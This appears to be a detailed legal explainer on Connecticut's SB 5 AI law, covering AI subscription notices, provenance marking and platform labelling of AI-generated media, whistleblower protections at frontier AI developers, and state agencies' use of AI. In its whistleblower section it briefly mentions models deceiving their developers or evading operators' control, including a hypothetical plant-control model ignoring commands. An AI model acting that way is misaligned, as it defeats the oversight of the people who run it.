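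Anthropic's plans show how complicated the limits can be. In July 2025 its limits reset every five hours, and that month it announced that it would add two weekly limits, one for overall use and one for its most advanced model. It promised five times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan on its $100-a-month Max plan and 20 times on the $200 one.

Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, D.C., filed a class-action complaint over Anthropic's Max plans, PYMNTS reported in June 2026. Kahn alleges that the real limits fell short of what Anthropic had advertised, were hard to understand and changed without clear notice. One five-hour session used 15% of Kahn's weekly allowance. At that rate, seven sessions would exceed the allowance, though 33 would fit in a week.

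News of the lawsuit came after the legislature had passed both bills, so the lawsuit cannot explain why Connecticut acted, although PYMNTS presents it as the reason such a law was needed. No sponsor appears to have said publicly why AI subscriptions needed a separate rule. The closest explanation is Maroney's comment on the general automatic-renewal law, in Capitol Dispatch's *How Connecticut’s New Law Protects Consumers From Unexpected Subscription Charges*, that companies could no longer quietly renew subscriptions without fair notice. The AI rule extends fair notice from the price of a subscription to what the customer gets for it.

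A proper notice might have helped someone in Kahn's position who lived in Connecticut and subscribed after October 1. "Twenty times Pro" means little to a buyer who does not know how much Pro allows, but the notice would have disclosed the weekly limits before the sale. It might not have shown how fast a coding session could use them up.

Even then, the rule would apply only if the customer was coding for personal use and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, counts as a system that generates images, audio or video. A customer who never received the notice could not sue under the rule, because only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each willful violation.

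## Marking AI-generated images, audio and video

Section 15 of SB 5 is meant to help people tell whether a picture, recording or video came from AI. Since October 1, 2026, companies that make large public generators have had to include provenance data in the content those generators produce. Provenance data is stored in the file or its metadata and lets people check the file's origin and history of changes.

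The company must include the data in a way that lets a consumer assess whether its generator created or materially altered the content. It must also use methods that make the data difficult to tamper with, remove or separate from the content. Both duties apply only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable, so a company can object that a method is too expensive or doesn't work.

A company can comply with Section 15 by marking a file with data that people see only when they open the file in a checking tool. The section does not require a visible label.

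The text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted does not require developers to make all synthetic content detectable, though some summaries include this duty. According to Biometric Update's *Connecticut expands privacy law with facial recognition, age assurance rules*, it begins on October 1, 2027, with exceptions for satire and art. That description resembles the committee's version of the bill, which legislators replaced in April. The bill tracker BillTrack50 lists both the broader duty and the enacted one. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes the enacted duty but dates it to October 1, 2027, a year late.

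### Which generators and edits the rule covers

The rule applies to anyone who "creates, codes or otherwise produces" a generator of images, audio or video that has more than one million users a month and is open to consumers for personal use. Government agencies are exempt. The act does not explicitly require the million users to be in Connecticut.

Section 15 leaves out:

- text;
- minor edits, such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, format conversion and changes of color or brightness;
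- business-to-business use, sale, licensing and distribution of a generator;
- products that only provide video games or interactive experiences, including virtual shops;
- systems used only for upscaling, noise reduction or compression.

A chatbot that writes an essay and illustrates it therefore has to mark the pictures but not the essay. The technical limits of marking text are a reason to treat it differently. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, explains that secure metadata works only for text in certain files, such as PDFs, and that paraphrasing can defeat a watermark in text.

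The act excuses only changes that do not significantly affect what people perceive or what the content means. Its list of minor edits includes "application of a filter", which could cause disputes. A filter that warms the colors of a portrait is plainly minor, but one that adds 30 years to the face is not.

The business exclusion may leave some apps uncovered. If a small company builds a popular photo app on an image model licensed from a larger company, the larger company can say that it only made a business-to-business sale, and the smaller one can say that it did not create the generator. The words "otherwise produces" might be broad enough to cover the app's maker.

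### How the C2PA standard works

The act names one standard as an example of a reasonable method. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. Records that follow the standard are called Content Credentials.

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a realistic photo of a flooded street in Hartford.

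1. The generator makes the image and writes statements about it, such as that it came from generative AI, which product made it and when.
2. The software computes a hash of the image, which is a short code that changes if the image changes, and adds it to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate links that key to the company. The statements and signature together form a "manifest", which the software attaches to the file.
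4. The user removes a car from the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program adds a new signed manifest that describes the edit and refers to the first one.
5. A viewer opens the file in a checking tool. The tool computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, checks the signature, and shows who signed and what they stated.

If someone changes the picture without recording the edit, the hashes no longer match and the tool reports a problem. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, and a valid signature does not prove that the picture or the statements about it are true. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, a signer can also leave part of the file outside the check, where the tool will not detect changes.

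### Screenshots, re-encoding and watermarks

The record is easy to lose. If a viewer takes a screenshot of the flooded street, the phone saves the picture as a new file without the manifest. A social media platform that re-encodes an upload to make it smaller also writes a new file, often without the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that most ways of uploading a file strip the record. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that simply saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it removed metadata that many platforms rely on.

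A checking tool finds nothing when an image has no record, whether the image is AI-generated or a photo from an older camera. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a picture is real.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes that the generator makes to the pixels or sound, which people cannot perceive but matching software can detect. Because the mark is in the content, it can survive a screenshot or compression. It holds much less information than a manifest, often just an identification number, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes how that number can link to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

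Watermarks have weaknesses too. Skilled attackers can remove or forge them, and viewers need the right software to read them. Young and colleagues recommend combining a signed manifest with a watermark, which can be used to recover the manifest if a platform strips it. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the study acknowledges that a manifest on its own is easily lost.

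This matters for the second duty in section 15. A C2PA signature makes tampering easy to detect, but it does not make the record difficult to remove. A company that adds only a manifest could argue that it used the standard named in the act. But the act requires reasonable methods "including, but not limited to" that standard, and several large companies already add watermarks as well. The Attorney General could reasonably expect a large image generator to include both a manifest and a watermark, at least for content where watermarks work well.

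### What happens after an upload

Social media platforms have no duty under section 15 to keep provenance data or show it to users. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* notes that Connecticut, like Washington State, regulates only the makers of generators, while California and Utah also cover large platforms and makers of devices such as cameras. But the act assigns a working group to propose signals for synthetic content on social media.

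Tests show how much this omission matters. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a single video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the data or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video came from AI, according to the AI Incident Database. In a larger test the same month, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%.

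Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labeled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October 2025.

Some failures came from incompatible metadata. Meta's generator used a different metadata format from Google's and OpenAI's, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognize it, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the format Meta used.

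The most recent test took place on September 21, 2026, ten days before section 15 took effect. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. After 24 hours they counted the automatic labels:

| Platform | Uploads | Labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
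| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

The tests used different tools and files, so the higher total does not prove that platforms improved after March. Even though nobody tried to hide where the files came from, the platforms missed 39% of them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded posts where they could and found that most of the original data was gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read, which include Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. This supports using a watermark as well as a manifest.

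Six of the ten tools attached signed C2PA records that a checking tool could verify. Meta AI, Kling AI and HappyHorse had ordinary metadata, which is easy to edit, and Luma had only a visible watermark. The researchers could have missed signals that their four checking methods do not read. If Meta AI, Kling AI, HappyHorse or Luma has more than a million monthly users and still adds nothing stronger, its maker would struggle to show that it meets section 15, because six competitors have found signed records practical.

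Several platforms belong to companies that also make generators. If Instagram strips the data from a Meta AI image, the state might argue that Meta has failed to use reasonable methods to keep the data attached. Meta could answer that its duty as the generator's maker ends when the user receives the file, and the act does not settle which reading is correct.

Labels are rarer on posts that people encounter in practice. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found by searching for terms such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 as deepfakes, meaning fabricated content realistic enough to pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label.

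### Whether people notice labels

Even when a platform adds a label, users may not see it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which people looked at faces labeled as AI-generated or human-made. The labels drew attention early, and there was no evidence that participants could reliably tell the two kinds of face apart without them.

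Wording and timing also affect how well a label works. The research firm MediaScience showed video ads to 900 people in the United States and compared four kinds of label with none. Awareness that AI had made the ad rose by 28% with a text label in the first three seconds and by 36% with one that stayed on screen throughout, according to TV Tech's *Study*. An icon was the most popular design but the least effective. None of the labels hurt the ads' performance, but MediaScience has an interest in that result because it has developed an AI video platform.

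People who notice a label may still misjudge the post. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images had labels and 82.1% when they did not. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seemed to judge whether a claim was true by whether its image had a label.

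Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found a similar side effect among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Labels lowered belief in AI images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but seeing labels also raised belief in unlabeled images by about 0.02. The study only weakly supports the worry that AI images that have lost their provenance data will look more credible because others have labels, since the increase was clear for genuine photographs but not for unlabeled AI images. The danger of a real photograph with a false caption is better documented, and section 15 could not address it even if every AI image kept its provenance data.

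### How California and the European Union compare

Connecticut's rule has the narrowest reach of the three:

| | Connecticut, section 15 | California AI Transparency Act | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | Makers of public generators with over one million monthly users | Makers of public generators with over one million monthly visitors or users | Makers of generative AI systems of any size |
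| Content | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video, text |
| Visible label | Not required | Makers must offer users the option | Required for deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest |
| Platforms | No duty | Duties from January 1, 2027 | No duty in Article 50 |
| Start | October 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by older systems |

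California's law began as Senate Bill 942 and was due to start on January 1, 2026, but a later bill moved the date to August 2, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). California requires the hidden data to specify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool for detecting their own content, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Connecticut does not list what the data must contain and does not require a detection tool.

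California also requires the marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues think current methods can't achieve that. Connecticut's standard of "difficult" is more realistic, but it is also easier for a company to claim it has met.

The EU's extension, which ended on December 2, applied only to the duty to mark content in a machine-readable form, and only to systems already on the market before August 2, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. Anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes has a separate duty to label them visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels as one measure very large platforms can take against risks such as election disinformation, but does not require them.

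A company whose generator meets California's requirements should need little extra work to comply in Connecticut. From January 1, 2027, California also requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data that follows recognized standards, keep it where technically feasible and show users what it indicates. Section 15 doesn't require platforms to do this, but people in Connecticut will benefit if platforms make the changes nationwide.

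## Protecting employees who report catastrophic risks

Section 2 of SB 5 covers only developers of the largest AI models, far fewer companies than the rule on generated media covers. Since October 1, 2026, it has barred these developers from having policies or contracts that let them punish employees for certain reports of danger. The reason, according to a committee report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), is that such models could help people who intend to cause catastrophic damage, and employees should be able to report dangerous activity without fear of retaliation.

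*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. These laws go further than Connecticut's. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Connecticut does not require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The legislature has also repealed a planned pilot of independent checks on AI models. Connecticut therefore depends on employees to report dangers inside a company, apart from what companies publish because of other states' laws.

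### The thresholds

A frontier developer is a person or company doing business in Connecticut that trains, or intends to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training also count, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training would exceed the threshold if it used another 3 × 10^25 for later training.

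A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the last full calendar year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

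- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and risks from lawful federal activity.

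These limits leave out some very large dangers. California's definition is nearly identical, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. It may also leave out hundreds of deaths that happen in separate incidents.

Connecticut's definition is even narrower. The April draft also covered a model that evades the control of its developer or user, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Legislators removed that item, although Scace notes that California and New York have it. The removal matters most for accidents. If a model running a chemical plant stopped responding to its operators' commands and caused an explosion, its actions might not match any of the listed crimes.

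### Which reports the law protects

Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m (reproduced by FindLaw), protects all employees of a frontier developer. It bars any employer from punishing an employee for reporting an actual or suspected violation of law to a public body, or for taking part in a public body's investigation at its request. Section 2 also bars a frontier developer from having a policy or contract that allows such punishment.

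The second protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address certain serious risks. These include catastrophic risks, harmful theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters it learns in training), a deadly loss of control, and some kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activity poses "a specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if they don't suspect that anyone broke the law.

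It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's similar wording could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments to that state's law for narrowing who qualifies. Neither law is likely to cover contractors, even though developers often use them to test models.

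In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, the Connecticut Business & Industry Association says it objected to adding AI rules to employee protections it considered robust, and worked with lawmakers to limit section 2. The objection is fair for the first protection, which mostly repeats existing law, but much weaker for the second, because section 31-51m does not cover a danger that is legal.

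In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describes section 2 as a ban on retaliation, but the section prohibits only rules, policies and contracts that permit retaliation. If a manager fired an evaluator in retaliation, against the developer's written policy, the developer might argue that it had complied. The Attorney General could answer that if the developer defends the dismissal, its policy in practice is to permit retaliation. This second reading fits the committee's stated purpose better, and the example below assumes it.

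### A safety evaluator and a sales employee report the same danger

In a hypothetical case, a developer has an office in Stamford and well over $500 million in revenue. A safety evaluator there finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, with details that are not public. A sales employee sees the test results in a shared folder. Both have good reason to think that releasing the model could kill more than 50 people, and the company fires them after they report the risk.

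Their protection depends on their jobs and on whom they told:

| | Told a manager | Told the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Section 2, which the Attorney General enforces | Section 2, and section 31-51m if the evaluator suspected a violation of law |
| Sales employee | Neither | Section 31-51m, but only if the employee suspected a violation of law |

The evaluator has wider protection but not always a better remedy. Section 2 lets the Attorney General sue but does not expressly let employees sue, so an evaluator who told only a manager would probably have to persuade the state to take the case. Under section 31-51m, an employee can sue for reinstatement, back pay and lost benefits, generally within 90 days of the punishment, and the court can award attorney's fees. A sales employee who wrote to the Attorney General about a suspected violation might therefore be able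 to sue when that evaluator could not.

The sales employee would have difficulty identifying a law that the company may have broken, because releasing a dangerous model is not clearly illegal. California's law might help, since it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and section 31-51m covers violations of "any state or federal law". If the release broke the company's framework, the employee could argue that this was a suspected violation of state law, though a court might decide that section 31-51m covers only Connecticut's own laws and federal law.

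Both employees might have other claims. According to Workplace Fairness, Connecticut courts allow a common-law claim for wrongful dismissal only when the employee has no statutory remedy. The sales employee who told only a manager could therefore try bringing such a claim. Another statute, in Justia's *2019 Connecticut General Statutes*, makes employers liable for punishing employees for constitutionally protected speech that does not substantially interfere with their work or their working relationship with the employer.

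The evaluator would do best to report both internally and to the Attorney General, and to name any law the company may have broken.

### Notices and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights in one of two ways. It can keep a notice posted in its workplaces, give an equivalent notice to each new covered employee, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each person acknowledges it. This duty began on October 1, 2026, but a developer that chose the yearly notice could argue that it has a year to send the first one. The sales employee in Stamford might see a poster but has no right to a notice.

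By January 1, 2027, each large frontier developer must also have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report a catastrophic danger anonymously. The developer must give the employee reasonable updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share all reports and updates with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer must keep the report and its updates from that person.

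The April draft was stricter, requiring companies to provide monthly updates that preserved the employee's anonymity, investigate every report, and act immediately to eliminate any danger the investigation confirmed. A June summary by Holland & Knight (2026) still listed the duties to investigate and act immediately, but neither is in the enacted text. A company that received the evaluator's report must say what it is doing about the nerve agent problem, but it could apparently say that it has decided to do nothing.

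Anonymity may also be hard to preserve. If only a few evaluators saw the test results, the company could easily guess who reported them. The Institute for Law & AI raises this problem with California's channel and notes that companies there are free to try to identify the employee. Connecticut's text does not forbid this either.

An employee can use the reporting channel on a good-faith belief, but is protected from retaliation only if they have *reasonable cause* for that belief. An evaluator who makes an honest but careless mistake could therefore use the channel properly and still be unprotected if the company works out who made the report.

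### A $1,000 penalty

A violation of section 2 carries a civil penalty of at most $1,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about that much every minute. The act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer failed to notify 300 covered employees and a court counted each failure as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $300,000, or about five hours of revenue for a company that size.

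The penalty alone will not deter a large developer, and a court order could matter more. The Attorney General can ask a court to cancel an unlawful contract, or to order the company to set up the channel or perhaps rehire the evaluator. The order would stay in force during an appeal. If the state wins, it can also recover its attorney's fees and the costs of its investigation and expert witnesses. In any serious case, these would probably exceed the penalty.

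### Which developers do business in Connecticut

The act does not define "doing business in the state". A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to Connecticut residents very likely qualifies, even without an office there. A developer that only offers a free model for download, and has no staff or paying customers in the state, has a better argument that it does not do business there.

Few companies meet the computing threshold. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under California's law, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is out of date. In November, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register under New York's law, which has the same computing and revenue thresholds.

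It is unclear whether section 2 protects employees who work outside Connecticut. The April draft required notices in workplaces "in the state", but the enacted text refers to "any workplace" the developer maintains. Read literally, that includes an office in San Francisco. However, courts are usually reluctant to apply a state's employment law to people who work outside that state. If section 2 covers only people who work in Connecticut, it may protect very few, because most of the leading American developers have their main offices in California.

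### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and was plainly the model for section 2. Its whistleblower section, also on FindLaw, is stronger in several ways:

- It bars contracts that *prevent* a covered employee from reporting a danger to the authorities or a manager, as well as those that punish the employee for it.
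- It also protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.
- Large developers must give monthly updates to employees who use the anonymous channel.
- Employees who sue and win can recover attorney's fees.

California also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Under Connecticut's section 31-51m, once the employer gives a legitimate reason, the employee must produce evidence that the reason is a pretext, according to Counsel Stack's *Connecticut Statutes § 31-51m*.

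This difference can decide a case. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denied. Outsiders can rarely tell which account is true, so the result may depend on which side has to prove its account. However, the executive's concerns were about child safety and probably would not have counted as concerns about catastrophic risk in either state.

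California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI calls meager compared with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, removed those protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must still publish a safety framework. They generally have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

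New York is also preparing to enforce its law. Its financial regulator opened registration for large developers in November, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit on November 17, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

New York has no whistleblower rule specific to AI, but this matters less than it first appears because the state's general whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety even when no law has been broken, and it also protects contractors. The Institute for Law & AI says the law can apply to a serious risk to even one person. The sales employee from Stamford would probably have a stronger claim in New York than in Connecticut, even though Connecticut has an AI-specific rule.

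## Rules for the state's own use and study of AI

Section 38 of SB 5 regulates the state government's use of AI. Since October 1, 2026, state agencies have had to follow state AI policies whenever they use AI to deliver public assistance benefits, or for any function that will materially affect people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. The rule also binds contractors and anyone else acting for an agency. The policies come from the Office of Policy and Management (OPM), which is the governor's budget and policy office, and the Department of Administrative Services (DAS), which runs much of the state's technology and purchasing.

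An agency that acquires an AI product must also complete an impact assessment, whatever it plans to use the product for. It must send the assessment to the DAS commissioner and post it online at least 60 days before putting the product into use. Under the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted, each agency posts its assessments on its own website, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research says they go on the DAS website.

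Connecticut has used AI in high-stakes work for at least a decade. In 2016 its child welfare agency began using a tool that compared open cases with earlier ones that had ended badly. The tool scored each child and used the scores to flag some cases for faster intervention. Some agencies that used it found that it seemed to miss urgent cases, according to Stateline's *AI Is Used Widely, but Lawmakers Have Set Few Rules* (2023).

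Public Act 23-16, the 2023 law on the state's use of AI, already required agencies to assess new AI systems for unlawful discrimination from February 2024. Section 38 mainly adds the duty to publish and the 60-day wait.

### Gaps in the rule

Section 38 does not define artificial intelligence or refer to the definition in section 17. It excludes cybersecurity tools, data analytics tools and systems "where artificial intelligence is incidental and not determinative". It is unclear whether that condition applies to all three or only to "systems".

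If the exclusion covers every data analytics tool, section 38 does not apply to risk-scoring tools like the one for child welfare, even though their whole purpose is to produce an AI prediction. The better reading is that the condition applies to data analytics tools too, because otherwise the rule would not cover some of the uses most likely to affect people's rights and safety.

The duty to publish an assessment applies only when an agency acquires a product. The 2023 law still requires an agency to assess a tool that its own programmers build, but section 38 does not clearly require the agency to publish that assessment. The same is probably true of an AI feature that a vendor adds to software the agency already has.

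Section 38 sets no penalty, names no enforcer and gives nobody an express right to sue. Someone who lost a benefit might be able to raise a violation in an ordinary appeal of the agency's decision, but they would first have to know that the agency had used AI.

### An example: scoring applications for food aid

If the Department of Social Services bought a tool that scores applications for food aid and sends the most suspicious ones to a fraud investigator, it would have to follow the OPM and DAS policies for as long as it used the tool, because the tool helps deliver a public assistance benefit. The same would apply if the department hired a contractor to do the scoring.

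If the department posts its impact assessment on January 4, 2027, it can start using the tool 60 days later, on March 5. The department may remove personal information from the published version, but section 38 has no provision for removing the vendor's trade secrets. During the 60 days, applicants and advocacy groups can read the assessment and object, but the department does not have to invite comments or answer them.

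In April the tool flags an application, and the family waits three extra weeks while an investigator checks it. Section 38 does not require the department to tell the family about the score, and it gives them no right to have a person reconsider it. They would keep whatever appeal rights food aid applicants normally have.

If the department had started using the tool in 2025, it would still have had to follow the policies from October 1, 2026. But it would probably not have had to publish an assessment, because it would have acquired the tool before that duty began.

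### The policy that agencies must follow

Much of section 38 depends on a policy that is older than the act. The Connecticut Office of Policy and Management (OPM) is responsible for state technology policy and DAS for operations, according to OPM's *State of Connecticut Information Technology Policy Governance Process* (2025). In late November 2026, the only AI policy on OPM's public list, *Policies*, was dated February 2024, although OPM had updated several other technology policies during 2026. DAS contributes the approval process and the inventory of AI systems.

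The State of Connecticut's *Policy AI-01 AI Responsible Use Framework* (2024) requires an impact assessment before an agency starts using a system and another every year after that. The agency, the vendor or an outside party can do the assessment, and the policy does not prescribe a method. The assessment places the system in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Risk | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minimal risk to individuals | Mostly automated, with procedures for human oversight |
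| Medium | Moderate risk to some groups of people | A team reviews the use, and people review high-risk decisions |
| High | Significant risk or widespread harm | A person keeps authority over all consequential decisions |
| Severe | Severe or irreversible consequences | Presumption against use without full human control, peer review and the AI Board's approval |

The chief information officer and the chief data officer lead the AI Board, a group of state officials with a subcommittee for high-risk proposals, according to the State of Connecticut's *AI Board and Governance*. The board can recommend how closely people should supervise a system, but AI-01 generally leaves the decision to the agency. In the food aid example, the department could rate its tool medium risk, and people would then have to review only the high-risk decisions.

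The state approves each AI tool only for particular uses. In April 2026, for example, the State of Connecticut's *Considering AI for Your Agency?* page listed ChatGPT as approved only for use with publicly available data. The page also refers employees to an internal hub for more guidance, so agencies may have newer instructions than those on the public list.

Before October 2026, AI-01 was an administrative policy. Under Section 38, an agency that ignores it when delivering benefits now breaks a statute. Section 38 covers all three branches of government and the public colleges, but AI-01 applies only to executive agencies and encourages the courts, the legislature and the colleges to adopt it. A court that buys an AI transcription service must therefore comply with standards that, by their own terms, do not apply to it. OPM could fix this by extending the policy, which calls for a review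 every year and is overdue for an update.

### What the state's AI inventory shows

DAS has to publish a yearly inventory of the AI systems that executive agencies use. In May 2026 the Connecticut Department of Administrative Services' *AI Inventory* listed 28 systems. Many are ordinary office products, such as Microsoft Copilot, Grammarly and Canva. Others do more sensitive work:

- the Labor Department searches its data for certain unemployment insurance claims;
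- the Treasurer's office looks for fraud in claims that people submit;
- the Department of Education scores students' written answers on optional tests;
- the Secretary of the State's office looks for false information about elections on social media.

DAS marked all 28 systems as having had an impact assessment. It marked only one, the cybersecurity product CrowdStrike, as used in decisions.

That second figure is hard to believe. The statute's question covers any system that informs or materially supports a judgment, as well as any that decides alone. A fraud index that helps staff decide which claims to investigate surely informs a judgment, as does a test score that a teacher can override or a list of suspicious posts that two people review before the state acts. DAS seems to have answered "no" whenever a person makes the final decision. If so, the column contains very little information,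 because agencies rarely let software act alone.

The inventory may also be incomplete. AI-01 sensibly leaves out low-risk features of other products, such as spam filters and auto-complete. But the State of Connecticut's *AI in Connecticut State Government* describes the inventory as a list of approved tools and uses, so it might miss anything employees use without approval. The inventory lists no child welfare tool, which probably means the agency no longer uses the one from 2016.

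Section 37 of SB 5 expands the inventory, starting with the one due by December 31, 2026. For each system, DAS must add the date of the last impact assessment, whether the system has access to personal information, and its known risks to residents, communities and state employees. The dates will show whether agencies repeat their assessments every year. However, DAS has to include these details only "to the extent practicable based on available data", which gives agencies an excuse to leave entries blank.

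DAS must also set definitions and reporting standards for agencies. It could use them to make clear that a system can inform a decision even when a person makes it.

Section 36 also requires the chief data officer to review agencies' most valuable data by January 1, 2028, and publish what companies and nonprofits could use for AI. The officer must first work out how to protect people's privacy and avoid discrimination.

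### The working group that will propose new laws

Section 18 creates a temporary working group whose recommendations could lead to Connecticut's next AI law. The act required legislative leaders and the governor to appoint the group's members by July 31, 2026, and the group to hold its first meeting by August 31. The group must report to the General Law Committee, which Maroney co-chairs, by February 1, 2027.

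The group has a long list of tasks for five months of work. Among other things, it must:

- propose legislation on general-purpose AI models and on signals for synthetic content on social media;
- recommend who should be liable when an AI agent acts for a small business;
- develop proposals for a technology court to hear disputes about AI and data privacy;
- recommend how to set up a permanent AI advisory council.

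The first task could matter most to AI companies because SB 5 has no general rules for the models behind chatbots, apart from its protections for frontier developers' employees.

Eight of the group's 16 voting members must represent business, six from the technology industry or companies that use AI and two from small businesses. Two others represent labor organizations, two are academics and two come from the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises the state. The General Law Committee's two chairs can each appoint anyone with relevant experience. No seat is reserved for a consumer, privacy or civil rights group, although the 13 nonvoting members include the Attorney General and the head of a state commission on women, children, seniors and equity.

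The group can act when at least half of its voting members attend, and a majority of those present decides, so five votes could be enough to adopt a recommendation. The legislature would still have to pass any new law.

The Academy of Science and Engineering may also send legislative leaders its own advice. Section 16 lets the leaders request unpaid fellows to study subjects such as businesses' use of AI and shared computing power for researchers. Any fellows must report by January 1, 2027.

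### The study of AI and jobs

The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy is studying how AI affects the state's workers. Section 29 requires the institute to report by January 1, 2027. It must examine, in particular, the effects on entry-level jobs, women, and groups underrepresented in the workforce. It must also plan for a range of scenarios, since nobody knows how quickly employers will adopt AI.

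The report may be most useful for improving the state's data. The institute must recommend what else the Labor Department should collect and how the state should track job losses associated with AI. Employers' new layoff disclosures will have existed for only three months when the report is due, and they leave out jobs that disappear without a mass layoff. The institute could recommend a more detailed layoff form or regular reports on hiring. The Labor Commissioner could probably adopt the form without a new law, but the hiring reports would probably require one.

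### A sandbox plan and a canceled pilot

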